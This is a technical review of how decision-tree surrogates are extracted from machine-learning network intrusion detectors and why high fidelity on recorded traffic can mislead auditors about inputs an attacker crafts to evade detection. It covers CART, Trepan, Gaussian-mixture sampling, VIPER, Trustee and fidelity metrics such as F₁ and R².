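# Fidelity of Decision-Tree Surrogates for Learned Intrusion Detectors under Adversarial Inputs

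## Intrusion detectors, surrogate trees and adversarial inputs

A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack. Older systems match traffic against signatures, which are rules people write for known attacks. Many newer ones use a *detector*, a machine-learning model trained on examples of traffic to label new traffic as harmless or as an attack. A learned detector can catch attacks that nobody has written a rule for, but it is usually too complicated for people to understand. This is a problem when an operator may cut off a customer because of an alert.

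A *surrogate tree* is a single decision tree fitted to copy a detector's outputs, giving analysts a simpler model to study. Its *fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the tree and the detector give the same label. Analysts usually measure fidelity on recorded traffic, both harmless and hostile, that nobody selected to make the two disagree. A tree can match its detector on every recorded input and still mislead analysts about how the detector will label an input that an attacker has built to evade it.

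### How traffic becomes a row of numbers

These detectors work on flows, which are groups of network packets. Claise, Trammell and Aitken (2013), in the internet standard *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol*, define a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and have certain properties in common. Traditionally, these properties are the source and destination address, the source and destination port, and the transport protocol, which together identify one direction of one conversation.

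Intrusion detection tools often combine the two directions of traffic into one flow. CICFlowMeter, the program behind the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* data set, treats the direction of the first packet as forward and the other as backward. It ends a TCP flow when the connection closes and, because UDP has no formal ending, ends a UDP flow after a timeout, such as 600 seconds. For each flow it then computes more than 80 *features*, which are numbers that describe the traffic but not its content. They include the duration, the number of packets and bytes sent each way, the longest and shortest packet lengths, the time gaps between packets, and counts of control flags.

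Each flow is now one row in a table, which is usually cleaned before use. In *UNAD+*, Alzubi and Stahl (2026) used CICIDS2017, a widely used five-day recording from the same Canadian institute. They removed addresses and ports, which can make a model depend on details specific to one recording, and rescaled every remaining feature by its minimum and maximum. The resulting dataset had 2,827,672 flows, about a fifth of them attacks, with 76 features each. After such rescaling, a flow is a point x in [0,1]ⁿ, where n is the number of features. The detector is a function f that maps each point to 0 (harmless) or 1 (attack).

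### How a detector labels a flow

A random forest combines decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of labeled flows, and outputs their majority vote. The forest that Alzubi and Stahl trained on CICIDS2017 has 100 trees, each with up to ten levels. A neural network passes a flow's features through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to produce a single score, and a threshold turns that score into a label. In their usual form, both models need examples of attacks to learn from.

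An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a row x into a few numbers and then rebuilds the row from them. Engineers train it on harmless flows only, so it rebuilds familiar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. If x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² serves as an anomaly score, and the detector outputs 1 when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Such a detector can flag attacks nobody has labeled yet, but learning from harmless traffic alone usually leads to false alarms. Alzubi and Stahl put an ensemble of 100 anomaly detectors (of other types than autoencoders) in front of their random forest. On CICIDS2017, the ensemble alone flagged 11.34 percent of harmless flows, and adding the forest reduced this to 0.18 percent.

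Each of these detectors takes a row as input and returns a label, and building a surrogate requires only those rows and labels.

### Trees, boxes and the two scopes of explanation

A decision tree labels a flow through a series of threshold tests on single features. For example, a small invented tree first tests whether the flow has more than 40 forward packets. If it does not, the tree labels it harmless. If it does, the tree tests whether the mean forward packet length is under 80 bytes, and labels the flow an attack if it is and harmless otherwise. This tree has three end points, or *leaves*. As *ReasonX* (2026) explains, the path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a conjunction of conditions, which a person can read as a rule. In this example, a flow with more than 40 forward packets *and* a mean length under 80 bytes is an attack.

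The same tree can be drawn on a plane, with forward packets on one axis and mean length on the other. Each test compares one feature with one number, so it cuts the plane at a right angle to that feature's axis, and the three leaves cover three rectangles. With 76 features, the rectangles become boxes in 76 dimensions, and every input inside a box still gets the same label. This structure makes trees readable but limits them. If the detector's boundary runs diagonally, a tree can only follow it in steps, and the two disagree in the corners of the steps. Adding leaves makes the steps smaller but the tree harder to read.

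A random forest consists of trees, so it also gives one label to each box. But the boxes of 100 trees overlap and cut the space into far more pieces than anyone could inspect. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) accordingly class a single tree as a white-box model and a random forest as a black box. They use "surrogate" to mean an interpretable model fitted to explain a black box.

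A *local* explanation accounts for one decision. LIME, a popular local method, alters the flow being classified many times, records how the detector's output changes, and lists the features that mattered most. A *global* explanation, such as a surrogate tree, is meant to describe the detector over all inputs. Alzubi and Stahl use LIME to explain single alerts and a tree to audit the forest as a whole.

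Combining local explanations does not necessarily produce a faithful global one. In *IDSForge*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined LIME's local models of an autoencoder into a single labeler to stand in for the detector. Its labels matched the autoencoder's on 15.89 percent of test flows in CICIDS2017.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

The fidelity of a surrogate tree T on a set of flows is the fraction of flows x for which T(x) = f(x). *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists this comparison of outputs as a common strategy, with references going back to 1995. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines fidelity as agreement under a specified evaluation distribution. Without that specification, a figure such as 99 percent has no settled meaning.

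The true labels appear nowhere in this definition. Four flows are enough to show the consequence:

| Flow | True label | Detector f | Tree T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 2 | harmless | attack | attack |
| 3 | attack | attack | attack |
| 4 | attack | harmless | harmless |

The detector raises a false alarm on flow 2 and misses the attack in flow 4. The tree repeats both mistakes. Its accuracy is 50 percent and its fidelity is 100 percent. An auditor should want this fidelity because the audit is meant partly to find the detector's mistakes. A second tree that labeled all four flows correctly would have 100 percent accuracy but 50 percent fidelity, and it would hide both mistakes from the auditor.

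Analysts train the surrogate tree on the detector's outputs instead of the true labels. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which extracts trees from a different kind of classifier, explains that any disagreement between the tree and the model is then a fault of the extracted rules, not of the model.

A surrogate's measured fidelity to a model can be higher or lower than its accuracy on real data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. Because the predictions are numerical, he scored agreement by R², the share of variance in one set of numbers that another accounts for. The surrogate reached 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the real costs. It predicted those costs less accurately than both the network (0.87) and a linear model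 fitted directly to the costs (0.78).

Fu and colleagues report a contrasting case from intrusion detection. They applied Trustee, the tree extractor that Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues built for network models (*AI/ML for Network Security*, 2022), to their autoencoder. On CICIDS2017, the resulting tree caught 99.81 percent of attacks but agreed with the autoencoder on only 50.71 percent of flows. The high detection rate is misleading because the tree also labeled more than 60 percent of harmless flows as attacks.

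Alzubi and Stahl, by contrast, report a fidelity above 99 percent for the tree they fitted to their random forest, on both CICIDS2017 and the older NSL-KDD data set. That tree copies only the forest, the second stage of their system, and not the anomaly detectors that run before it. The detectors and test conditions differ too much for the two results to show which extraction method is better. Fu and colleagues suspect that a single tree can only roughly approximate an autoencoder's curved boundary. A forest already divides the input space into boxes, as a tree does, so it may well be easier to copy.

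### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An *adversarial input* is one that someone has deliberately shaped to make a model give a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, distinguishes supplying such inputs from tampering with a model's training data. In intrusion detection, the attacker typically aims for evasion, altering an attack flow until the detector labels it harmless.

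When an altered flow evades the detector, the surrogate tree may also label it harmless. The tree has then copied the detector's mistake, and an analyst who reads the tree carefully could find the weakness before an attacker does. It is more damaging if the tree and the detector label the altered flow differently, because the tree then misleads the analyst about how the detector handles the inputs an attacker is exploiting.

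Attackers can change a detector's input features only indirectly, through the packets they send. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, sort features by how far an attacker can change them without breaking the attack. Padding a packet changes the length features, and pausing between packets changes the timing features. In practice, an attacker cannot change the destination address, because the attack would miss its target, and features of the server's replies are very hard to influence. Changing some features also changes others, so an attacker cannot, for example, lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions.

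Within those limits, an attacker can make large changes to a flow, because it only has to remain a working attack, whereas an altered photograph has to look unaltered to a person. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that other researchers question how practical evasion is, because an outsider rarely knows the detector's algorithm or can query it. Those doubts concern how often altered flows will occur, and they are no reason to expect the tree and the detector to agree on such flows.

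### Two features that move together

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give a very small example of how perfect fidelity can fail. It concerns models in general but carries over directly. Let x₁ and x₂ be two features, centered on zero, that always rise and fall together in the data, so that they always have the same sign. A flow is in truth an attack exactly when x₁ ≥ 0. Then take

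- the detector: f(x) = 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0;
- the tree: T(x) = 1 when x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0.

The tree tests a feature that the detector ignores. This makes no difference on the data, because whenever one feature is at or above zero, so is the other, and fidelity is therefore 1. Both models also have an accuracy of 1, so checking against the true labels would not expose the problem. A better fitting algorithm would have no basis in these data for choosing the right feature, because splits on x₁ and x₂ reproduce the detector's labels equally well.

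If the two features instead vary independently, and each is as likely to be positive as negative, the four combinations of signs are equally common. The tree and the detector agree on two of them, so fidelity drops from 1 to 0.5 although neither model has changed.

An attacker who controls x₂ can cause the same disagreement between the tree and the detector in a single flow. The attack needs x₁ ≥ 0, so the attacker leaves x₁ alone and pushes x₂ below zero. The detector then labels the flow harmless, while the tree correctly labels it an attack. Because of that correct label, an analyst who trusted the tree to describe the detector would wrongly conclude that evasion requires changing x₁, and hence giving up the attack. The detector would pass the audit even though an attacker can evade it by changing only x₂.

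This gap can affect many flows. Suppose both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the attacker can shift x₂ by at most 0.3. Every flow that starts within 0.3 of zero, or 30 percent of all flows, can then cross the detector's threshold without crossing the tree's, even though the average disagreement between the detector and the tree on the original data is zero.

Many real features are strongly correlated, though rarely perfectly. *rCamInspector* (2025), a study of traffic from hidden cameras, reports that 20 of its 62 usable features could be dropped because each had an absolute correlation above 0.9 with another, but it keeps all 20. In CICIDS2017, according to *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance* (2026), the numbers of forward and backward packets are strongly correlated with each other and with the total length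 of the forward packets. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) finds a positive but weaker link between packet counts and byte counts in UNSW-NB15, another common data set.

Only some of these correlated pairs help an attacker. The closest pair that *rCamInspector* names, with a correlation of 0.99, consists of two measures of the bytes sent forward, and padding a packet would raise both. Packet counts and byte counts, however, rise together because of how people and programs normally use a network. Padding packets raises the byte count without changing the packet count, and sending smaller packets does the reverse, where the attack tolerates it. A tree that has substituted one of these features for the other is therefore vulnerable in a way that its fidelity score doesn't reflect. The score is an average that weights each region of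 feature space by its share of the evaluation data, as Burger's analysis of regional errors makes explicit, and ordinary traffic contains almost no cases with many packets and few bytes.

In the two-feature example, agreement between the surrogate and the detector on ordinary data implies nothing about any flow on which the signs of x₁ and x₂ differ. A stronger conclusion about inputs an attacker chooses needs a further premise, either about the detector or about which features the attacker can change and by how much.

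## Extracting a decision tree from a detector

An analyst extracts a surrogate tree by sending inputs to the detector, recording the label it returns for each, and fitting a tree to the results. Most methods fit the tree in much the same way but differ in which inputs they send. This choice matters under attack because an attacker can craft inputs unlike any the analyst sent, and the tree labels those only by extending the label of other inputs in the same leaf.

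### Recorded flows only

The simplest method runs the detector on flows the analyst already has. In *ReasonX*, the user needs a few lines of code to train a neural network, replace the true labels with the network's predictions, and fit a tree of at most three levels to the relabeled data.

The usual fitting algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees), from 1984. It starts with every row in one leaf, tries every feature with every threshold, and makes the split that leaves the labels on each side as uniform as possible. It then repeats the search on each side. CART is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each step and never revises an earlier one. Without a size limit, it keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single label. Jacobs and colleagues point out that such a tree has perfect fidelity but is largely an artifact of the fitting method.

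The recorded flows don't determine exactly where CART should place a threshold. Suppose the detector labels every recorded flow with 30 or fewer forward packets harmless and every one with 50 or more an attack, and the recording contains nothing in between. Any threshold from 30 to 50 reproduces these labels, and CART programs usually take the midpoint, 40. If the detector switches at 48, an attacker who trims a 50-packet attack to 45 packets evades it, although the tree predicts an alert. Fidelity on the recorded flows is still 100 percent. When features always move together, the recorded flows also don't determine which one CART should split on, as in the earlier example where splits on x₁ and x₂ fitted equally well.

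Using a detector's internal values to extract a tree does not necessarily make the tree's thresholds more certain. In *Eclectic Rule Extraction for Explainability of Deep Neural Network based Intrusion Detection*, Ables, Childers and colleagues (2024) distrust methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs, because these ignore its weights. For each hidden layer, they fit a tree that predicts the network's labels from the layer's internal values. They relabel the flows with that tree's rules, then fit a second tree that predicts the new labels from the original features. The final rules reproduce the network's outputs with 99.9 percent accuracy. But both trees are fitted to the same recorded flows, so a threshold that could lie anywhere between 30 and 50 packets is as uncertain as before.

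Random forests are an exception. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest can be compiled into a single tree that gives the same output on every possible input. However, even the smallest such tree may be far too large to read, and most detectors cannot be converted this way.

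### Trepan and generated examples

An analyst who can query the detector freely is not limited to recorded flows. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used such queries in Trepan, a program that extracts trees from neural networks. Ordinary tree fitting has less data for each split as the tree grows deeper, and Trepan was meant to fix this. One of their data sets had 303 heart patients, so four levels of even splits would leave fewer than 20 in each branch.

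To choose a split, Trepan generates examples that satisfy every condition on the path from the top of the tree to the current node, such as "more than 40 forward packets". It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, and the network labels the resulting example. In the experiments, Trepan considered at least 1,000 recorded and generated examples in total before each split. It also generates examples to decide whether a node should become a leaf, which requires about 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the examples there share a label.

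Drawing features separately breaks the correlations between them. In the two-feature example, a split on x₁ then matches the detector on only half of the generated flows, so Trepan is more likely to choose x₂.

A large data set can remove this advantage. The minimum of 1,000 examples includes recorded ones, and near the top of a tree fitted to 2.8 million flows, recorded flows alone exceed it many times over. A version of Trepan that generates examples only to reach the minimum would generate none there and could still split on x₁. The leaf check would then prevent the x₁ ≥ 0 side from becoming a leaf, because the detector labels half the generated flows on that side harmless. But the next split could again be chosen using only recorded flows, all of which have the same label. An analyst applying Trepan to network traffic should therefore require some generated flows at every split.

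Drawing each feature separately also produces impossible flows, such as one whose longest packet is shorter than its shortest. The detector labels these too, so the tree may use splits to describe the detector's behavior on traffic no attacker could send.

Trepan decides which node to split next by the score

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the estimated share of examples that arrive at node n, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those examples. A node that few examples reach has a low score even if the tree is badly wrong there. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 internal nodes, so such a node might never be split.

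With that limit, fidelity on held-out examples ranged from 85.7 to 95.9 percent across four data sets, none of them about network traffic. Trepan's splits can also combine conditions, for instance by requiring any two of three. The leaves of such a tree are not boxes, which complicates later calculations that rely on boxes. An analyst who needs boxes should restrict Trepan to single-feature splits.

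### Fresh samples inside each leaf

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also generate new inputs, but draw them from a model of the features taken together. They first fit a mixture of Gaussians, a set of K bell-shaped clouds, to the training data:

p(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ ∏ᵢ N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ²).

Cloud j has a weight φⱼ and, for each feature i, a center μⱼᵢ and a spread σⱼᵢ. Expectation maximization fits the clouds by alternating between estimating which cloud each row belongs to and adjusting the clouds to fit their rows. Features vary independently within a cloud, so the mixture can represent a correlation between features only by placing several clouds along it. P denotes the fitted distribution.

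The tree starts as a single leaf. To evaluate a leaf, the algorithm draws n new inputs from the part of P that lies inside the leaf's box and labels them with f. If the box runs from sᵢ to tᵢ along feature i, the algorithm first picks a cloud with probability proportional to

φⱼ ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

which is the cloud's weight times the share of it inside the box. (Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.) It then draws each feature from that cloud's bell curve, cut off at sᵢ and tᵢ. Every draw lands in the box. The older "born-again trees" method draws from the whole distribution and throws away whatever misses the box, so a leaf that receives one draw in 10,000 gets almost no data.

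The algorithm uses these samples to compare splits by their Gini gain. The impurity of a box C is

H(C) = Pr[C] × (1 − Σᵧ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²),

with all probabilities taken under P. The second factor is 0 when the detector gives one label throughout the box and 0.5 when two labels are equally common. The gain of a split is the impurity of the box minus the impurities of the two boxes it creates. The algorithm finds the best split for each leaf, carries out the one with the highest gain, gives each new leaf its majority label, and repeats until the tree reaches its size limit or no split has any gain.

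Because the gain from a split includes the factor Pr[C], splitting a rare region gains little however mixed its labels are. If the two labels are equally common in a leaf that covers 20 percent of P, a perfect split gains 0.1. The same split in a leaf that covers 0.1 percent of P gains 0.0005, so the algorithm splits the common leaf first. The algorithm can sample the rare leaf just as densely, but under a size limit it may never split it.

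Bastani, Kim and Bastani compared their trees with CART trees fitted to the same models' labels, and theirs had higher fidelity on every problem. On a forest trained on prostate cancer data, their tree had a fidelity of 0.900 and the CART tree 0.818, measured by F₁, a score that balances missed cases against false ones. Their trees were also more repeatable than born-again trees. On a diabetes problem, two of their trees extracted in separate runs shared on average 52 percent of their splits with n = 2,000 and 67 percent with n = 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were 22 and 25 percent.

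### What the convergence theorem covers

Bastani, Kim and Bastani also prove that their tree converges as the number of samples grows. Let T* be the *exact greedy tree*, the one the algorithm would build if it could compute every probability under P exactly, and let T̂ be the tree it builds from n samples per estimate. For any η > 0 and δ > 0 there is an n for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

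Pr[T̂(x) = T*(x)] ≥ 1 − η, for x drawn from P.

The proof shows that each threshold in T̂ approaches the corresponding threshold in T*, so that fewer and fewer inputs end up in the wrong leaf.

This inequality compares T̂ only with T*, which can itself be a poor copy of the detector f. Suppose P is uniform on the square where x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, the detector outputs 1 when 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, and the tree is limited to one split. The exact greedy tree then tests whether x₁ ≥ 0. It disagrees with the detector wherever x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ have opposite signs, which is one eighth of the square. More samples bring T̂ closer to T*, so its disagreement with the detector approaches 12.5 percent, and only more splits can reduce that figure.

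The agreement is also an average under P, a distribution fitted to recorded data. With η = 0.01, the two trees may differ on 1 percent of P, and that 1 percent could contain every altered flow an attacker would send.

The theorem also assumes that no two splits tie for the highest gain. Bastani, Kim and Bastani consider an exact tie very unlikely in practice, but the two-feature example has one: if P matched the data perfectly, x₁ and x₂ would have the same gain and T* would not be well defined. An imperfect P breaks the tie. With a single cloud centered at zero, half the samples have features of opposite sign. With one cloud for the positive half of the data and one for the negative half, each matching its half's mean and spread, about 8 percent do. With many narrow clouds placed along the data, the share falls toward zero, and the few remaining cases lie close to the origin. Fitting P more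 closely to the recorded traffic therefore tests the detector less on the unusual combinations an attacker could create.

### VIPER and imitation learning

*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a shorter version of the same work, shows how little average agreement can reveal. Bastani, Kim and Bastani extracted two 31-node trees from a controller for cart-pole, a task in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The tree built with CART chose the same action as the controller in 83.8 percent of test states, and the tree built with their own method did so in 86.8 percent. When the trees controlled the cart, the CART tree scored 35.6 and the other tree scored 190, compared with 200 for the original controller.

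One likely reason for such a gap is that every action in a control task affects the next state. After one wrong move, a tree can reach states the original controller would never have entered, where it has no labels. Imitation learning addresses this by labeling the states the copy itself reaches. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm from 2011, the current copy acts, the original model (the "teacher") labels the states the copy visited, and the next copy trains on all the data gathered so far.

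*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adapts DAgger to decision trees in an algorithm called VIPER. The teacher acts in the first round, and the latest tree acts in each later round. The teacher labels every state visited, and VIPER adds the labeled states to a pool. It then resamples the pool, favoring states where a wrong action can lose more future reward, and fits a CART tree to the sample. After N rounds, it returns the tree that does best in cross-validation. The weight of a state s is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), which is the most future reward that one wrong action in s can lose. Here V(s) is the future reward if the teacher acts throughout, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if the first action is a and the teacher acts afterwards.

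The paper uses a small constructed problem to show why such weights are useful. One policy matches the teacher's action in all but one state but gets no reward, while another disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere and gets nearly the maximum reward.

On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to match the teacher's perfect score, and DAgger needed one with 7,967. DAgger's guarantee does not cover these trees, because it requires a convex loss function, and VIPER's use of CART is a heuristic. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees also fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance.

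Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama copied a network that plays a simplified Pong into a 31-node decision tree, and both played perfectly in ordinary games. A program that checks logical formulas then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, though it may fail from others. The researchers fixed the tree by adding one node at the top, then proved that the fixed tree never loses.

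VIPER's way of finding new inputs has no direct equivalent in flow classification. The label a surrogate tree gives one flow does not determine which flow comes next, so running the tree on recorded traffic produces no new inputs. An extraction method for detectors has to search for informative flows, as minimax extraction does by looking for those on which the current tree fails.

### Trustee, step by step

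Trustee, the extractor by Jacobs and colleagues, takes its correction step from imitation learning and applies it to a fixed data set. It works as follows:

1. Label every flow in the data set D₀ with the detector. The labeled flows form the pool D.
2. Draw M flows at random from the pool.
3. Divide them into a training part and a test part.
4. Fit a CART tree to the training part.
5. Find the test flows on which the tree and the detector disagree.
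6. Get the detector's labels for those flows and add the flows to the pool.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 N times (the inner loop), and select the tree with the highest fidelity.
8. Prune that tree to its k largest branches and add it to a list of candidates.
9. Repeat steps 2 to 8 S times (the outer loop), and return the candidate with the highest average agreement with the others.

Step 6 only adds copies of difficult flows that were already in the pool and that the detector labeled in step 1. A flow that the trees have misclassified in ten rounds is in the pool eleven times, so it is eleven times as likely to be drawn as a flow with one copy. As a result, CART gives more weight to flows that are hard to fit, but it gets no new information about how the detector behaves between or beyond the recorded flows.

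Step 7 selects by fidelity and not by accuracy, but fidelity here still means agreement on flows from D₀.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with S = 10, N = 50, M = 30 percent of the data and k = 10, which means fitting 500 trees. The Trustee package, according to its documentation, instead runs the outer loop 5 times by default and bases each tree on 2,000 samples unless the user specifies a fraction. The project's sample code overrides both defaults with the paper's values. In one of the paper's experiments on CICIDS2017, 30 percent of the data was 593,123 flows, compared with the default of 2,000. A kind of flow that makes up one in 10,000 of the data has about an 18 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of 2,000. A report of a Trustee tree should therefore state the settings.

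### The ablation results

Jacobs and colleagues tested Trustee's design by changing one part at a time. They compared versions with and without the extra copies from step 6 on three detectors. The copies were unnecessary for two of them, whose extracted trees had at most 7 and 47 nodes. The third detector was a random forest trained on CICIDS2017 to recognize 13 kinds of attack. The trees extracted from it had up to 1,491 nodes, and the copies made them about 20 percent smaller and raised fidelity by 2 to 3 percent.

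Selecting trees by accuracy instead of fidelity made no significant difference. All three detectors were highly accurate, so their labels nearly matched the true labels. Jacobs and colleagues expect the choice to matter more for detectors that make more mistakes.

They also compared four ways of keeping the Heartbleed tree small. Limiting its depth worked worst. Limiting the number of leaves, cost-complexity pruning (a standard method) and Trustee's own pruning all gave similar fidelity for a given number of branches, though the two pruning methods did slightly better when fidelity was 0.9 or more. The advantage of Trustee's method is mainly convenience, because the user directly sets how many branches to read.

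### Pruning by sample count

Trustee's *top-k pruning* ranks the branches of a tree by how many flows in the data each one classifies, and keeps the k largest. One tree extracted from the Heartbleed forest had 899 nodes before pruning, which for a binary tree means 450 branches. Jacobs and colleagues set k to 3, so pruning removed all but three of them.

They argue that the small branches often reflect overfitting to the training data and that a reader can ignore them for practical purposes. This is reasonable for their own goal, which is to find signs that a model has learned a shortcut, such as recognizing an attack by its port number. A shortcut that determines how most of the data is classified will be visible in the largest branches.

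An auditor concerned with evasion needs the small branches too. Suppose one branch covers flows with many packets and very few bytes, which the detector labels harmless, and 0.01 percent of recorded flows fall there. Removing the branch merges its box into the larger one around it. If the larger box is labeled "attack", the tree now disagrees with the detector on every flow in the removed box. Its fidelity on recorded traffic falls by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. But an attacker who can reshape flows to fit the removed box can always evade the detector, while the pruned tree predicts an alert.

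Jacobs and colleagues are right that a branch fitted to a handful of flows is unreliable, so keeping every branch is not a full solution either. But an analyst who can query the detector can generate more flows in the region a small branch covers and check whether the branch matches the detector's output there, much as Trepan and the Gaussian-mixture method do. A branch that passes this check is worth keeping if attackers can reach it, however few recorded flows it covers.

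Trustee samples at random, so running it again with a larger k usually prunes a different tree rather than simply restoring the missing branches. The analyst can see what pruning removed by examining the unpruned tree from the same run, which the software returns with the pruned one.

### Agreement among the extracted trees

Trustee has an outer loop because its results vary from run to run. Jacobs and colleagues ran the algorithm 50 times on the Heartbleed forest with S = 1, which switches the outer loop off. Most of the resulting trees agreed closely with the others, but a few averaged only about 80 percent agreement. Choosing the candidate with the highest average agreement avoids these outliers.

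Agreement between two trees is the share of inputs on which they give the same label, and Trustee measures it on flows from the data set. The same greedy algorithm fits all the candidates to overlapping samples of the same flows, and in the published algorithm the pool, with its extra copies, carries over from one outer round to the next. Anything about the detector that the data leave undetermined is therefore undetermined for every candidate.

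In the two-feature example, if CART breaks ties by taking the first feature, all ten candidates test x₁. They agree with one another on every possible input but disagree with the detector wherever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. If CART breaks ties at random, some candidates test x₁ and others test x₂. They still agree on every recorded flow, so each has an average agreement of 1, and the score does not distinguish the trees that match the detector's rule from those that do not.

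Choosing the tree with the highest average agreement can reject the better tree. Suppose two of three candidates are identical and the third differs from them on 1 percent of flows, because only its sample included enough of some rare traffic to show how the detector labels it. Each identical tree has an average agreement of 99.5 percent with the other two candidates, and the third has 99 percent. Trustee returns one of the identical trees, although only the third matches the detector on the rare traffic.

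## Measuring agreement on ordinary traffic

To measure a tree's fidelity, an analyst runs the tree and the detector on the same flows and compares their outputs. The flows should not have been used to fit or choose the tree. Several measures can summarize the comparison, and the same two models can score 99 percent on one and zero on another.

### Agreement on labels

The simplest measure, used so far, is the share of flows that the tree and the detector label the same. One minus this share estimates the average disagreement, the probability that they label a flow from ordinary traffic differently.

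The share of flows on which the tree and the detector agree is a poor measure of fidelity when one label is rare. Suppose the detector flags 100 of 10,000 test flows as attacks and the tree flags none. They agree on 9,900 flows, or 99 percent, but on none of the 100 that the detector flagged. A tree with a single leaf labeled "harmless" would get the same score, and an analyst could learn nothing from it about what triggers an alert.

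The problem becomes visible when agreement is computed separately for each of the detector's labels. In this example, it is 100 percent on the flows the detector passes and 0 percent on those it flags. If a publication gives only the overall figure, a reader can still calculate a lower limit for agreement on flagged flows. In the worst case, every disagreement falls on a flagged flow, so the tree agrees on at least 1 − d/q of them, where d is the average disagreement and q is the share of flows that the detector flags. When d and q are both 1 percent, the limit is zero. If the detector flagged 20 percent of flows, the same 99 percent overall agreement would guarantee agreement on at least 95 percent of the flagged ones.

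Jacobs and colleagues measure label fidelity by F₁, treating the detector's labels as the truth. If both models flag a flows, only the tree flags b, and only the detector flags c, then

F₁ = 2a / (2a + b + c).

The F₁ formula leaves out flows that both models classify as harmless, so a large harmless majority can't raise the score. In the example, a = 0 and therefore F₁ = 0.

However, F₁ for the harmless label is 0.995, and software often reports an average over the labels. The plain average here is 0.50, and the average weighted by class size is 0.985. A fidelity given as "F₁" therefore needs a note on how it was averaged. When Jacobs and colleagues test one detector's accuracy on campus traffic, their average of 0.282 matches the average weighted by class size (the plain average would be 0.284). If they averaged their fidelity scores in the same way, a score could be high even when agreement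 on a rare class was poor.

Some attacks are so rare that even agreement measured across all flagged flows can hide a tree's disagreement with the detector on them. Jacobs and colleagues set aside a quarter of CICIDS2017 for testing, and only three of its roughly 700,000 flows were Heartbleed. A tree that disagreed with the detector on all three would lose 0.0004 percentage points of overall agreement. They also point out that even a tree with poor overall fidelity may have one branch that covers most of a class, and that this branch can expose a flaw in the detector.

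To correct the imbalance, they repeated rare flows until every class was the same size, then retrained the detector and extracted the tree. The Heartbleed branch of that tree holds 7 percent of the samples, so a tree that ignored Heartbleed would lose several points of fidelity. But the repeats add no information, and the balanced data contain only a handful of distinct Heartbleed flows. If an analyst splits the data after balancing, copies of the same flow can land in both the training and test sets.

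### Agreement on anomaly scores

An autoencoder produces an anomaly score before it produces a label, and a tree can copy the score by giving each leaf a number. The usual measure of fidelity is then

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(sᵢ − tᵢ)² / Σᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)²,

where sᵢ is the detector's score for input i, tᵢ is the tree's, and s̄ is the detector's average score. A perfect copy gets 1, and a tree that outputs s̄ for everything gets 0.

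R² has no lower limit. Suppose the detector gives four inputs the scores 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2, and their squared differences from it add up to 12. A tree that always outputs 1 has a total squared error of 16, so R² = 1 − 16/12 = −0.33. This tree copies the detector less accurately than one that always outputs 2. A tree fitted by least squares can't have a negative R² on its own training data, because each leaf outputs the average score of the inputs in it. If such a tree has a negative R² on other data, its leaf values predict the scores there worse than the average of those scores would.

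R² also differs from agreement on alerts. If the alert threshold in this example is 3, a tree that outputs 1, 1, 1 and 11 agrees with the detector on every label, yet its R² is −2.

A high R² can be equally misleading about label agreement. Kitsune, a detector built from an ensemble of autoencoders, scores each packet using 115 running statistics of recent traffic. Jacobs and colleagues extracted a three-leaf tree from it with an R² of 0.94. The leaves output 0.018, 5.338 and 12.49, so raising the alert threshold from 6 to 12 changes none of the tree's labels, but it cancels every Kitsune alert with a score between 6 and 12. If operators act on alerts, the analyst should fix the threshold and report label agreement as well as R².

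Burger generalizes R² to Target-Model Skill, defined as 1 − D(tree)/D(reference), where D is a model's average squared difference from the detector and the reference is any simple predictor the analyst chooses. If the reference always predicts the average score, the skill equals R². The measure is also useful for labels, where a natural reference is a single leaf that always outputs the more common label. The tree that flagged none of the 10,000 flows is identical to this reference, so its skill is 0 despite its 99 percent agreement.

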